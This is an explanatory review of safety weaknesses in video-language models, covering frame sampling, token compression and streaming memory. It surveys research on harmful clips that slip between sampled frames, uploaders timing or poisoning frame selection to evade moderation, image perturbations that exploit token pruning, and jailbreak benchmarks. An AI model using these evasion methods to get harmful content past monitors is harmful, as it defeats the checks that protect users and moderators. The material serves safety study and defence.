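# Temporal reasoning as an attack surface in AI models that watch video

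## How AI models watch video, and what would make a failure temporal

A video-language model is an AI system that takes video frames and a text, such as a question or an instruction, and answers in text. Students use these models to summarise lectures, and content moderators use them to review more footage than they could watch. Part of what a video conveys depends on the order of its frames, including which event came first, how something moved, and what caused what. A model can recognise everything in each frame and still get the sequence wrong.

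This matters for safety because the video often comes from someone other than the person who relies on the answer. Security researchers call all the points where an input someone else controls can make a system fail its attack surface. If models handle time badly, time may be one of these points, and tests that use only still images would miss it. Whether time is a weak point depends first on what a model receives when given a video, which is much less than the full video.

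### From video file to answer

Most openly available models reuse parts built for text and single images. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The first step, frame sampling, keeps only a few evenly spaced frames, typically 8, 16 or 32. A two-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames. If 16 are sampled, the stride (the time between neighbouring sampled frames) is about eight seconds, and the model receives nothing from in between.

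A visual encoder, a network trained on images and their captions, then converts each sampled frame into visual tokens. Each token is a vector that represents one patch of the frame. Token compression then pools, merges or drops tokens to reduce their number. A common method averages the tokens of neighbouring patches, which can shrink a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, a quarter as many tokens. LLaMA-VID, one of the models that Cao and colleagues survey, keeps two tokens per frame. A projector, another trained network, maps the remaining tokens into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's text as one sequence and writes its answer. In this basic design, the encoder processes each frame separately, so only the language model compares frames.

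Developers discard so much because the sequence has a maximum length:

N · P′ + L ≤ B

Here N is the number of sampled frames, P the number of visual tokens per frame before compression, P′ the number after compression, L the number of text tokens, and B the input limit of the language model. Cao and colleagues give B as 8,192 tokens for OpenAI's old GPT-4. If the text takes 192 of those, 8,000 remain for the video, which is enough for 40 frames at 196 tokens each or 163 frames at 49 tokens each. Spread over an hour of film, 163 frames are still 22 seconds apart. A developer can include more frames with less detail in each, or fewer frames with more detail, and either choice loses information. The two kinds of loss are different, though. A blurred corner of a frame is a problem of image detail, even when the length of the video forced the blurring.

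### What the leading models of 2026 accept

Input limits have since grown more than a hundredfold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page, that model takes up to 922,000 input tokens and accepts text and images but not video. Databricks, which hosts AI models for business customers, accepts up to 500 still images per request for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but no animated ones. Anthropic's *Vision* guide, which applies to Claude Fable 5.2 among others, also describes only still images. Most Claude models accept up to 600 of them per request through the programming interface and analyse them together. Anthropic says Claude uses only the first frame of an animation.

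Anyone who wants these models to work on a video therefore has to cut it into frames first. At one frame per second, ten minutes of video becomes 600 images. Developers sample the frames in their own code, so two applications that run the same model can miss different things. Researchers also have to choose how to sample frames. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models on 30 tasks, with at most 64 frames for each model, and Claude 4 Sonnet came first overall. A result like that depends on both the model and how the benchmark chooses frames.

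Google's Gemini models accept video files. According to Google's developer documentation, they receive one frame per second by default, at 66 tokens per frame in low resolution or 258 in high, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. With some overhead, the total is roughly 100 tokens per second in low resolution or 300 in high, so an input window of a million tokens holds about three hours of low-resolution video or one hour of high-resolution video. Developers can change the frame rate, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at the default setting.

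In a second, agentic mode, the model itself loads parts of the file in a loop, choosing the moments, the frame rate, and whether to fetch frames, sound or a transcript (Doshi and Lučić, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, 2026). In one long-video test that the trade outlet PPC Land (2026) picked out from Google's figures, tokens per query fell from 397,600 to 47,700 while accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%. Google lists this mode for four of its smaller Flash models and for "later models", which might include Gemini 4 Carbon, announced by Kavukcuoglu in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). The fixed frame rate remains the default.

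In the agentic mode, the model does not sample frames at a fixed stride. If it can resample a suspicious second at a higher rate, it should miss less of what happens there. But it chooses which frames to load based on the user's question. If a user asks for the three main arguments of a lecture, the model is unlikely to load frames from a stretch in which nobody speaks. Better scores on questions about known events therefore do not measure how often the model would find harmful content that nobody asked about.

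### Two kinds of safety failure

The first kind is omission, in which the model fails to report harmful content that a human viewer would see. Cao and colleagues consider a person who skims a video and trusts the summary to mention anything violent or criminal in it. Here the attacker is whoever made or altered the video, and the user is the victim. The researchers measure this failure with the harmful omission rate, the percentage of videos with harmful content whose summary leaves that content out.

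A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help it was trained to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, and the video is part of the input. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests two forms of jailbreak with 2,264 pairs of video and text. In one, the text states the harmful aim openly and the video illustrates it. In the other, the text looks innocent but refers to something in the video, and the request is harmful only when the two are combined.

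The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

An attack's measured success rate depends on which judge decides whether an answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues use another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, to rate each answer from 1 to 5. They average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, and count an answer as harmful if the average exceeds a threshold tuned on 1,132 human-labelled answers. The judge agrees with the human majority in 91% of cases. Other judges do much worse on the same answers. Keyword matching flags 46% of the harmless ones as harmful, while HarmBench, a specialised classifier, misses 43% of the harmful ones. Attack success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.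 A difference between video and still images under a single judge is more informative, as long as the judge errs equally often on both.

### Four ways of depending on time

A model can depend on time in several ways, which require different tests and fixes. For example, a camera on a commuter train might film a man stealing a wallet from a woman's backpack.

The model has to receive frames from the right moments. The theft takes two seconds, so if frames are sampled eight seconds apart, it will usually fall between two of them. This is the least demanding of the four dependences, since a single well-placed frame might be enough to raise suspicion, and the model doesn't have to combine information across frames. A test on still images would still miss the failure, because somebody has already chosen the image.

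The model also has to perceive order and motion. If the hand goes into the backpack empty and comes out with a wallet, the clip shows a theft. If the same frames run in reverse, the hand goes in with the wallet and comes out empty, and the clip shows a man returning something that the woman dropped.

A model must also combine segments into one meaning. Suppose a video never shows the moment a man steals a woman's wallet. In one shot he watches her put it away, in another he stands close behind her in a crowd, and in a third he is gone and she is searching her bag. Each shot is harmless alone, but a viewer infers the theft from all three. A model could perceive order and motion perfectly within every shot and still fail to infer the theft.

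Last, the model may have to react in time. A streaming system processes video as it arrives, so it can't use later frames. Its warning is useless if it comes after the man has left the train, even if it is correct, or if the system gives one every time someone stands close to a backpack. A model that does well on complete recordings may do badly on streaming video.

Strictly, a temporal blind spot is a safety failure that occurs because a model has to combine information across time. Failures involving order, motion or the combining of segments fit this definition directly. A theft that happens between two sampled frames fits it only loosely, because the information never reached the model and better reasoning about time would not recover it.

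### The argument for a distinct risk

The case that video brings a risk of its own rests on three premises.

1. Some harm becomes visible only across time.
2. Models combine information across time poorly.
3. Safety training covers text and still images better than it covers video.

If they hold, tests on still images miss some of the failures that video can cause.

The first premise is close to certain as a general statement, and the three shots on the train are enough to establish it. It is much less clear how often such harm occurs and how much of it the existing tests contain. Researchers could check whether the premise holds for a given test by showing people the single frames, one at a time and out of order. If those people mark the same videos as harmful as people who watched the whole clips, none of the harm in that test depends on time. There is some reason to expect this result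 for part of Video-SafetyBench, because Liu and colleagues made each of its videos by generating a still image of the harmful subject and then adding motion to it. Where the text is a question about a device in the video, one frame may be enough to identify the device.

The second premise would be wrong if models matched people on questions that nobody can answer from single frames, using videos of the length people actually watch. This premise also goes out of date fastest. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which all have successors, so a weakness in those models is only a reason to look for the same weakness in current ones.

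The evidence for the third premise is indirect. Liu and colleagues list six earlier safety benchmarks for models that take images, and none includes video. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about trustworthiness benchmarks. Both observations concern what researchers test, but developers may train on material that no public benchmark contains. The premise would be wrong for any model that refuses the same harmful request equally often whether it comes as text, with a still image or with a video.

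The first two premises together predict omissions, and the third separately predicts jailbreaks. For example, if a developer trained a model to refuse harmful requests about photographs but neglected video, the model might fail on a video in which nothing moves. Proving the third premise would therefore show that tests on still images are insufficient, but it would also offer a cause for jailbreaks that has nothing to do with time.

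A model that cannot follow a sequence will fail to report the harm in it, but it will also be of little use to someone who wants help with that sequence. Wang and colleagues say that better performance brings a higher risk of misuse. Progress in temporal reasoning could reduce omissions but also make some jailbreaks more effective.

### What static controls rule out

Researchers test whether a failure is temporal by removing temporal information from the video and seeing what changes. This kind of comparison run is called a static control. The clip with the hand and the wallet shows what three of these controls can reveal.

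Suppose a model watches a clip of a theft and reports nothing unusual. The researcher can submit the sampled frames as separate images and ask what each one shows. If none of them contains the thief's hand, the fault lies with the sampling. If the hand is there but the model mistakes it for a strap, the fault lies with image recognition. The researcher can rule out both explanations only if the model describes every frame correctly and still misses the theft. The images must have the same number of visual tokens as the frames had, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the level of detail rather than from timing. Token counts can differ widely, with a full-HD still using 2,691 tokens on recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's table, and a video frame on Gemini using at most 258.

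Now suppose the model does report a theft. The researcher takes the frame in which the man holds the wallet above the open backpack and repeats it for the length of the clip. This removes the change from frame to frame but keeps the format, the number of frames and the number of tokens the same. If the model still reports a theft, it was probably reacting to one suspicious picture. This control is even more useful for jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues found a higher attack success rate with videos than with still images and attribute the difference to the temporal sequence. But a video also differs from a single image in format and length. If a frozen video weakened refusals as much as a moving one, the events in the video could not be the reason.

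Shuffling the frames keeps all the pictures but removes their original order. In the train example, the most informative shuffle is a simple reversal, which turns the theft into the return of a lost wallet. A model that reports a theft both forward and in reverse is not using the order. Shuffling is less informative for the version with three separate shots, because a viewer might suspect a theft in almost any order. Showing each shot alone is a better control for that version.

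A model that ignores frame order would be just as accurate after the frames are shuffled. Wang and colleagues, however, reorder or remove frames and treat steady accuracy as a sign of robust temporal understanding. Their test can distinguish that understanding from ignoring order only when the correct answer changes with the order, as in the wallet example.

None of these controls fits the live camera, where the problem is that the model responds too late. The natural comparison there is to give the model the complete recording. If it then identifies the theft, it can recognise the event, and during the journey it lacked either the later frames or the ability to decide without them.

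## Events that fall between the sampled frames

Suppose a person collapses on camera, and the whole event takes four seconds. The chance that a model receives no frame of it depends on two numbers, the length of the event, d, and the stride, s. From the moment the person starts to fall, the wait until the next sampled frame is somewhere between zero and s seconds. If the fall comes at a random moment, every wait in that range is equally likely. The model receives nothing when the wait is longer than d, so

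chance of missing the event = max(0, 1 − d/s)

The maximum only matters for events that last longer than the stride s, because at least one sampled frame always shows such an event and the chance of missing it is zero. On average, d/s sampled frames show an event of duration d.

| Frames the model receives | Stride | Chance of missing a 4-second event | Average number of frames that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
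| 16 from two minutes | 8 s | 50% | 0.5 |
| 16 from one hour | 240 s | 98% | 0.02 |
| 600 from one hour | 6 s | 33% | 0.67 |
| One per second, any length | 1 s | 0% | 4 |

Most Claude models accept 600 images per request, so the third row is about the best a developer can do for an hour of video in one request. One frame per second is enough to catch the collapse, but a punch that takes half a second has an even chance of falling between two frames.

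With a fixed number of frames, doubling the length of the video halves the chance of catching a brief event. Cao and colleagues overstate this effect by calling it exponential. They also simulated the sampling, with 10,000 random placements for each setting. With 16 frames, a segment shorter than 6% of the video never appeared in more than one frame. The formula gives nearly the same limit, since one stride is then a fifteenth of the video. Cao and colleagues use this result to justify testing four-second segments in videos of about a minute. But 16 frames from a one-minute video are four seconds apart, so a four-second segment would almost always appear in one of them.

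The formula applies only if nobody chose the moment of the event. An uploader who knows which frames a system samples can do better than chance, and this weakness is older than video-language models. *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) showed that a few sparsely placed images could determine all the labels Google's service gave a video. *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the service processing only the first frame of every second. Developers can now set the frame rate, and some systems pick frames by content, which makes the sampled moments harder to predict, but Google's default for Gemini is still one frame per second.

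### How often models leave out a brief event

Cao and colleagues took 200 ordinary videos from a public dataset and replaced four seconds of each, at a random point, with a full-frame clip of violence, crime or pornography. They define omission as leaving content out of a summary, but in this test they asked five open models a yes-or-no question that named the harm, such as whether the video contained violence, and counted every "no" as an omission. A direct question should be easier than a summary because it specifies what to look for, but the models answered "no" for 99% of the videos with violence, 91% of those with crime and 100% of those with pornography.

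Sampling alone should not produce rates this high. Cao and colleagues' example videos run from 1:34 to 2:39. If a model receives 16 frames from videos of that length, the formula gives a miss rate between 36% and 62%.

Some of the models usually receive more than 16 frames. lmms-lab's *LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2* model card gives a maximum of 64, and its example code spaces all 64 evenly. The example in lmms-lab's *LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B-Qwen* model card uses 32. Cao and colleagues list the usual settings for the other three models. They do not report how many frames each model received in the test, so the expected misses below hold only if the test used these settings.

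| Model | Usual number of frames | Expected misses in a two-minute video | Measured omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 64 | 0% | 95% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 32 | 0% | 93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 4 to 64 | 90% to 0% | 100% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 8 or 16 | 77% or 50% | 97% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 16, chosen by content | 50% if evenly spaced | 98% |

The uncertainty about frame counts matters less than it might seem. Let m be the chance that the sampler misses the segment and O the measured omission rate. If a model never reports a segment it did not receive, the share of received segments that it leaves out is

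(O − m) ÷ (1 − m)

For VideoLLaMA2, this comes to 87% with eight frames and 94% with 16. For LLaVA-Video-7B, it is 95% with the usual 64 frames and would still be 90% with only 16. In each of these settings, the models left out about nine in ten of the segments they did receive.

*Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by four of the same researchers, provides a more direct check. It again used four-second harmful segments. Over 48 videos, an evenly spaced sampler that kept 32 frames passed on an average of 0.92 harmful frames per video. The formula predicts about the same number for videos of roughly 136 seconds, the length implied by the paper's figures. At that spacing no segment can appear in two sampled frames, so about 92% of the segments must have appeared in one. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, failed to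 recognise the harm in 87.5% of 24 such videos. Sampling accounts for perhaps eight of those 87.5 percentage points. The samples are small and may not contain the same videos, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

This conflicts with the researchers' own explanation of the failure. In the first paper, they note that ShareGPT4Video does no better than the other models, although it picks frames by content, and they conclude that the main cause is how few frames a model receives. But the result can be explained at least as well by a model receiving a harmful frame and not reporting it. In the later paper, ShareGPT4Video's method of picking frames kept 1.52 harmful frames per video, more than even spacing did.

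If the model receives a clear picture of the harm and still answers "no", the failure is not temporal, because a single image would have shown the harm.

### Harm that is present in every frame

Cao and colleagues tested two more conditions in which every sampled frame would include harmful content. In one, a small harmful clip played in a corner of the picture for the whole video. In the other, a half-transparent harmful clip covered the whole picture throughout. Human viewers could see the harm clearly in both.

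With the corner patches, the models answered "no" for 98% of the videos with violence, 87% of those with crime and 76% of those with pornography. With the overlays, the rates were 93%, 82% and 93%. Removing every gap in time made little difference. Averaged over all models and categories, omissions fell from 97% for the brief segments to 87% for the patches and 89% for the overlays.

Neither the patch nor the overlay is a perfect static control, because a patch can lose detail when the model compresses each frame, and an overlay requires the model to separate two pictures. A cleaner comparison would take the one sampled frame that shows the full-frame clip, give it to the model as a still image, and ask the same question. The other frames would be the cause of the model missing the clip only if it answered "yes" to the still image and "no" to the video.

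Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its visual encoder, SigLIP, on 100 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones in each category. They tested the encoder with a probe, which reads a yes-or-no classification directly from a network's internal output. The encoder and the full model were about equally accurate on harmless videos, but the full model was clearly worse on harmful ones. Both had the same inputs, so missing frames cannot explain the difference. The researchers conclude that the language model makes too little use of the visual tokens and relies too much on text.

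That explanation is plausible, but a strong bias toward answering "no" would produce the same pattern. A model that always answers "no" is right about every harmless video and wrong about every harmful one. A probe on the encoder does not have this bias, because it makes only one decision, which does not depend on wording. Measuring the probability the model assigns to "yes" could distinguish the two explanations. If that probability rises when harm is present but stays below one half, the information has reached the language model but does not change its answer.

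There is good evidence that these models' tendency to say "no" is not absolute, though they seem to need a lot of harmful footage before they answer "yes". LLaVA-Video-7B reported the harm in more than 80% of videos when the harmful clip filled a quarter of the picture throughout. In the later paper, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video also recognised most of the harmful segments when they received several harmful frames instead of one.

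The model sometimes answered "yes" without recognising the harm. When Cao and colleagues asked for details, the answers sometimes described a harmless scene from the original video as the crime, and also gave wrong times for the event. In one example, the inserted clip showed a theft, but the model described a woman with long blonde hair in a hospital. The omission rate counts such an answer as a successful detection, so the true failure rate is somewhat higher.

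The test has other limits. Cao and colleagues published the final version in March 2026, but the five models date from 2024 and have 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers left out larger models because their two graphics cards could not run them. Each category contains only ten harmful clips, which they reused across the 200 videos, so one clip that is hard to recognise affects many results. The clips are also unrelated to the videos around them. In real footage, the frames before and after a collapse usually show some sign of it, such as a person on the floor or a crowd gathering, so a model that missed the fall might still infer it.

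### Choosing frames by content

An obvious alternative to even spacing is to choose frames by what they show. Cao and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Semantic sampling drops frames that closely resemble their neighbours, which leaves more variety, but the selection does not depend on the user's question. Prompt-guided sampling scores each candidate frame on how well it matches the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

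The later paper compares three prompt-guided methods. Differential Keyframe Selection takes one candidate frame per second, scores the candidates with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, and lowers the scores of frames that resemble those around them. Adaptive Keyframe Sampling also starts from one frame per second but selects frames from across the whole video. FRAG (Frame Selection Augmented Generation) takes 256 evenly spaced candidates, scores each one with a full video-language model, and keeps the best 32 regardless of where they occur in the video.

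All three greatly reduced omissions. Across six models and six categories of harm, the average omission rate for a plain four-second segment was 42% with Differential Keyframe Selection, 30% with Adaptive Keyframe Sampling and 17% with FRAG. Three of the models were also used in the earlier test, where their omission rates were between 95% and 98%. With FRAG, those rates fell to 14% for LLaVA-Video-7B, 17% for VideoLLaMA2 and 25% for ShareGPT4Video. The categories of harm differ slightly between the two tests, but not enough to explain a drop this large.

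The improvement comes mostly from including more of the harmful frames. At one frame per second, a four-second segment supplies four harmful frames, and Adaptive Keyframe Sampling and FRAG passed on between 3.5 and 3.8 of them on average. Even spacing already delivered one harmful frame in most videos, but one was usually too few. Sparse sampling therefore contributes to the failure more by leaving the event with a single frame among 31 harmless ones than by skipping it. The number of harmful frames doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the two methods kept about equally many and FRAG still had little more than half as many omissions as Adaptive Keyframe Sampling.

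It is unclear whether a model needs several harmful frames or a high proportion of them to report an event. Cao and colleagues believe that the proportion matters. At one frame per second, a two-minute video yields 120 frames, and a four-second event appears in four of them, or 3.3%, which is close to the 3.1% from one frame out of 32. A higher frame rate would therefore ensure that the model receives the event, but would do little to make the model report it unless the number of harmful frames matters instead. Neither paper varies the number and the proportion separately. LLaVA-Video-7B would have received about two harmful frames out of 64 at its usual setting and still left out 95% of the segments. This fits with the proportion mattering, but it is only one model.

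The researchers also tested the selectors under the best possible conditions, using a description of the harmful clip as the query. A moderator would rarely have such a description. They note that a general question, such as whether a video contains violence, separates the harmful frames from the rest less sharply. If a user asks for a summary, the query doesn't favor frames of a collapse over any others. An uploader may also try to lower the score of harmful frames, which is the main subject of the later paper.

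The formula also applies to selectors, because they can choose only from the candidate frames they start with. FRAG starts with 256 frames, which are 14 seconds apart in an hour of video, so it misses 72% of four-second events before it scores any frames. The methods that start from one frame per second avoid this loss, but they must score 3,600 frames for the same hour.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *MarKey* that many frame selectors score each frame separately and so choose several that show the same thing. Their method adds frames one at a time, based on what each contributes to those already chosen, and it outperformed earlier methods on six video-understanding benchmarks. This might improve safety, since it should help a selector cover more of the different events in a video. But it might also make models less likely to report harm, because it reduces the repetition that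 seems to have led them to do so.

### What current models are likely to miss

In their first paper, Cao and colleagues suspected that proprietary models share the weakness, because Gemini 1.5 Pro took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video. Gemini now samples one frame per second by default, so a four-second event always appears in about four frames. Cao and colleagues report that the open model Qwen3-VL can take up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames, which are less than two seconds apart even in an hour-long video. They limited it to 32 frames in their tests, so the 87.5% omission rate does not describe the model as its developers intended it to run.

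With settings like these, the sampler is unlikely to miss a four-second event. Events shorter than a second remain a problem, as do long videos that an application reduces to a limited number of still images.

Gemini's agentic mode could help with very short events, since Doshi and Lučić say it can find moments that last less than a second. They also announced that the mode would power "Ask YouTube", which answers viewers' questions about a video. Those viewers usually did not make the video, like the user Cao and colleagues worry about.

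Which mode a user gets depends on the product. Google's developer documentation lists the fixed rate as the default for all Gemini models, while Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe Gemini 3.7 Flash as the first model with agentic processing on by default. The same model may therefore receive different frames of the same video on the two platforms. The developer documentation generally recommends the agentic mode, but recommends the fixed rate for short clips where every frame matters. That exception seems to cover searching a short clip for a brief harmful event.

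No one appears to have published a repeat of the brief-segment test on current proprietary models. Cao and colleagues left such models out of their later paper because outsiders can neither inspect nor replace the part that samples frames. That is a good reason to exclude them from a study of selectors, but a researcher could run the original test without that access by submitting the altered videos, asking the same questions and counting the answers.

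The closest recent evidence comes from ordinary social media videos. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares several models' verdicts on 300 videos with those of two human annotators. Gemini flagged 58% of the harmful videos when it received the full video and 52% when it received selected frames. However, 41% of the videos it flagged were harmless when it received the full video, compared with 32% when it received frames. Qwen flagged 24% of the harmful videos either way, and GPT-4o-mini, which received only frames, flagged 47%.

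These models still fail to flag much of the harm that people recognise, but the audit does not single out brief events. Some of the harm may be in speech or in context that the annotators understood and the models did not. If gaps between frames were the main cause, Gemini and Qwen should have done much better with the video than with the frames.

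## What is lost when long videos are compressed

Even a frame that reaches the model can lose most of its content to compression before the language model processes it. Compression helps fit a video into the input limit and also saves computation. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the open model LongVA turns 128 frames into more than 18,000 tokens. The language model compares tokens in pairs, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the number of tokens. Keeping a quarter of the tokens cuts that computation to about a sixteenth.

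### Pooling, merging and dropping tokens

Pooling averages neighbouring patches within a single frame and can shrink a 14 × 14 grid of tokens to 7 × 7. An object that fills all four averaged patches is preserved almost intact, but one that fills a single patch contributes only a quarter of the new token. Pooling therefore mainly loses detail about small objects, such as a wallet at the far end of a train carriage, and this happens in photographs as much as in videos.

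Merging works across frames. Neighbouring frames often look alike, so a model can average the tokens for the same patch over several of them. Suppose this token is b while nothing happens in the patch, and b + s in the one frame that shows an event. The average over k frames is

(k · b + s) ÷ k = b + s/k

Averaging k frames shrinks a signal that appears in only one of them to 1/k of its size. For example, if one component of the token is 0 in ordinary frames and 4 during the event, averaging eight frames, only one of which shows the event, leaves 0.5.

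The practical loss can be smaller than 1/k suggests, because averaging also reduces random differences between frames, such as camera noise. If the noise is independent between frames, averaging k frames divides it by √k. Over 16 frames, the signal falls to a sixteenth, but the signal-to-noise ratio falls only to a quarter. A network trained on merged tokens might learn to use such a weak signal.

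No training can recover the order of the merged frames, though, because their average is the same whichever way the video runs. In the basic design, the encoder processes each frame separately, so if all the frames of the hand and the wallet fall into one group, the theft and the return of the wallet produce identical tokens.

More careful methods merge only tokens that resemble each other. They often measure resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. Suppose the token for an empty patch is (10, 0) and the model merges tokens with a similarity above 0.9. A token of (10, 10) has a similarity of 0.71 to the empty patch, so it stays separate. A token of (10, 4) has a similarity of 0.93, so the model averages it with the empty patch. This merging therefore preserves striking events better than small changes.

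Other methods score each visual token by importance and drop all but the highest-scoring ones. In the version that Zhang and colleagues study, the score is the average attention that the token receives from parts of the user's text. Attention is the weight with which one token draws on another. If the model keeps 20% of 196 tokens, 40 continue unchanged and no later layer can use the other 156. If the user asks about the slides in a lecture, the tokens that show a knife at the edge of the picture may score low and be dropped. A similar loss can occur when a system chooses whole frames by their relevance to the question.

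### The memory of a streaming model

A streaming model has to compress without knowing how long the video will last. For every token it processes, its language model stores intermediate results for reuse in a KV cache, which grows until the model has to discard something. The simplest rule is a sliding window, which discards the oldest frames. *POINTS-Long* (2026) uses a model with a 64-frame window as its baseline and attributes that model's poor long-term recall to the discarded frames.

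Other systems score the stored tokens and keep the highest-scoring ones from the whole stream. They usually have to do this before anyone asks a question, so *StreamMem* (2025) uses stand-in queries to estimate which tokens will matter. If the real question concerns something else, the model may have discarded the evidence needed to answer it.

The memory can be very small compared with the video. In one set-up in *KeyMem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each second of video produces 64 tokens and the memory holds 512, or eight seconds' worth. The model therefore retains a tenth of the tokens after 80 seconds and 4% after 200. It cannot recover the information in a dropped token, because the system does not store the video.

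### Failures that appear only after compression

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether compression makes models less safe. The four main ones all used still images.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL on ordinary questions about images, with and without compression. In the main test, the compressed models kept 20% of their visual tokens. Altering the images to disturb the ranking of tokens cut the accuracy of compressed models by 56.6% on average, while uncompressed models kept 92% of theirs. On questions about which objects are present, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88% to 36% with compression and from 98% to 92% without it. The attack did much more damage when the model kept fewer tokens. Under attack, LLaVA answered 60% of these questions correctly with half of its tokens, but only 16% with a tenth.

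The researchers also tested why compression makes a difference. They added random noise to images and had the compressed model either rank the noisy image's tokens as usual or use the ranking from the clean image. Using the clean ranking restored most of the lost accuracy, so the noise lowered accuracy mainly by changing which tokens the model kept.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter count. It included only images for which the model answered correctly both with and without compression. It counted a failure only if altering the image made the compressed model answer wrongly while the uncompressed model still answered correctly. The tests ran LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 image-question pairs from each of three benchmarks, using four compression methods that kept between 32 and 192 of the model's 576 image tokens (6% to 33%).

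An attack designed without knowledge of the compression method or the number of tokens caused such failures in 20.35% of cases on average. The rate was 12% with 192 tokens and 29% with 32. Li and colleagues allowed much smaller changes to the images than Zhang and colleagues did in their main test, so the two averages are not comparable. When Li and colleagues ran the earlier attack under their own conditions, it caused these failures in only 3.2% of cases. The evidence that the weakness exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

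Li and colleagues also took images that had caused a failure and swapped some of the retained tokens for discarded ones, keeping the total the same. Swapping 7.5% of them at random repaired 17% of the failures, while a guided swap repaired 42%. The guided swap used the correct answer, so it couldn't serve as a defence, but the experiment confirms that failures depend on which tokens a model keeps as well as how many.

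### Pruning and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks test compression differently, because the failure is a harmful answer rather than a wrong one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran three image jailbreak benchmarks on LLaVA-1.5-7B with eight compression methods, plus random removal for comparison.

| Compression | Tokens removed | Attack success rate |
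|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.0% |
| Random removal | 75% | 52.7% |
| Six methods that keep important tokens | 75% | 59.8% to 63.2% |
| LLaVA-MQT, learned queries | 99.3% | 46.8% |
| LLaVA-Mini, learned queries | 99.8% | 32.0% |

Removing tokens at random did not raise the attack success rate, even though it removed as many tokens as the six importance-based methods. The loss of tokens alone therefore cannot explain the increase under those methods.

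Wang and colleagues think that background tokens act as a buffer. Let S be the total weight of the harmful parts of an image, before the model scales all weights to add up to one, and N the weight of the harmless parts. The share of attention that goes to the harmful parts is

ρ = S ÷ (S + N)

If S is 2 and N is 6, S makes up 25% of the total. A method that drops five sixths of the background reduces N to 1, which raises S's share to 67%. Random removal shrinks S and N by the same proportion on average, so the share stays near 25%. The researchers support this account with an experiment in which artificially sharpening a pruned model's attention raised the attack success rate from 58% to 65%.

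Learned queries are a small set of trained vectors that collect information from every patch, so the background still contributes, which fits the buffer account. But the two models that use them have their own training, which could also have changed how often they refuse. LLaVA-Mini at least kept its general ability, averaging 64.6% on ordinary tasks, compared with 64.5% for the original model.

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about compression in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. They removed the visual tokens with the weakest connection to the text, which they suspected of confusing the language model. They used separate validation data to choose the layer and the share of tokens to remove (25%, 50% or 75%). Across three jailbreak benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 20.4% to 33.7%, and its share of harmless answers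 from 40.0% to 50.1%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's refusal rate rose from 15.5% to 24.4%.

The title claims more than the results support. Gu and colleagues tested four other compression methods, and none raised Qwen's share of harmless answers. On LLaVA-OneVision, two raised it and two lowered it. Part of the improvement from pruning came from choosing the best layer for each benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, Qwen refused 33.7% of requests without pruning, 39.5% with the best layer for that benchmark, and 35.6% with one fixed layer.

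The method also reduced hallucinations, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. The share of Qwen's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 23.4% to 15.4%. On a second hallucination benchmark, however, Qwen's accuracy rose by less than one point and LLaVA-OneVision's fell by about one.

Some of the extra refusals may have occurred because pruning made text in images harder to read. Qwen's score on a text-recognition benchmark fell from 861 to 753 after pruning, and the jailbreak benchmark SafeBench puts harmful instructions into images as text. A model that cannot read the instruction may give a harmless answer without having become more cautious. Gu and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", which could include apologies for being unable to read something. But Qwen's scores for general perception and reasoning did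 not fall, so pruning did not damage its vision in general.

### How far the results can be reconciled

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because Zhang and Li count wrong answers to ordinary questions, while Wang and Gu count harmful answers. Losing a token can make wrong answers more likely and harmful answers less likely. For example, if compression removes a weapon from the model's input, the model cannot mention it in a summary or explain how to use it.

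The effect of compression also depends on whether the attacker expects it. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks built for uncompressed models often became weaker after compression. In one test, such an attack reduced Qwen's accuracy to 17% without compression but only to 31% with it. None of the attacks in Gu and colleagues' main experiments was designed to account for the pruning they used. Pruning could therefore protect a model from attackers who ignore it but make the model more vulnerable to those who plan for it. Testing this would require an attack designed for Gu and colleagues' method.

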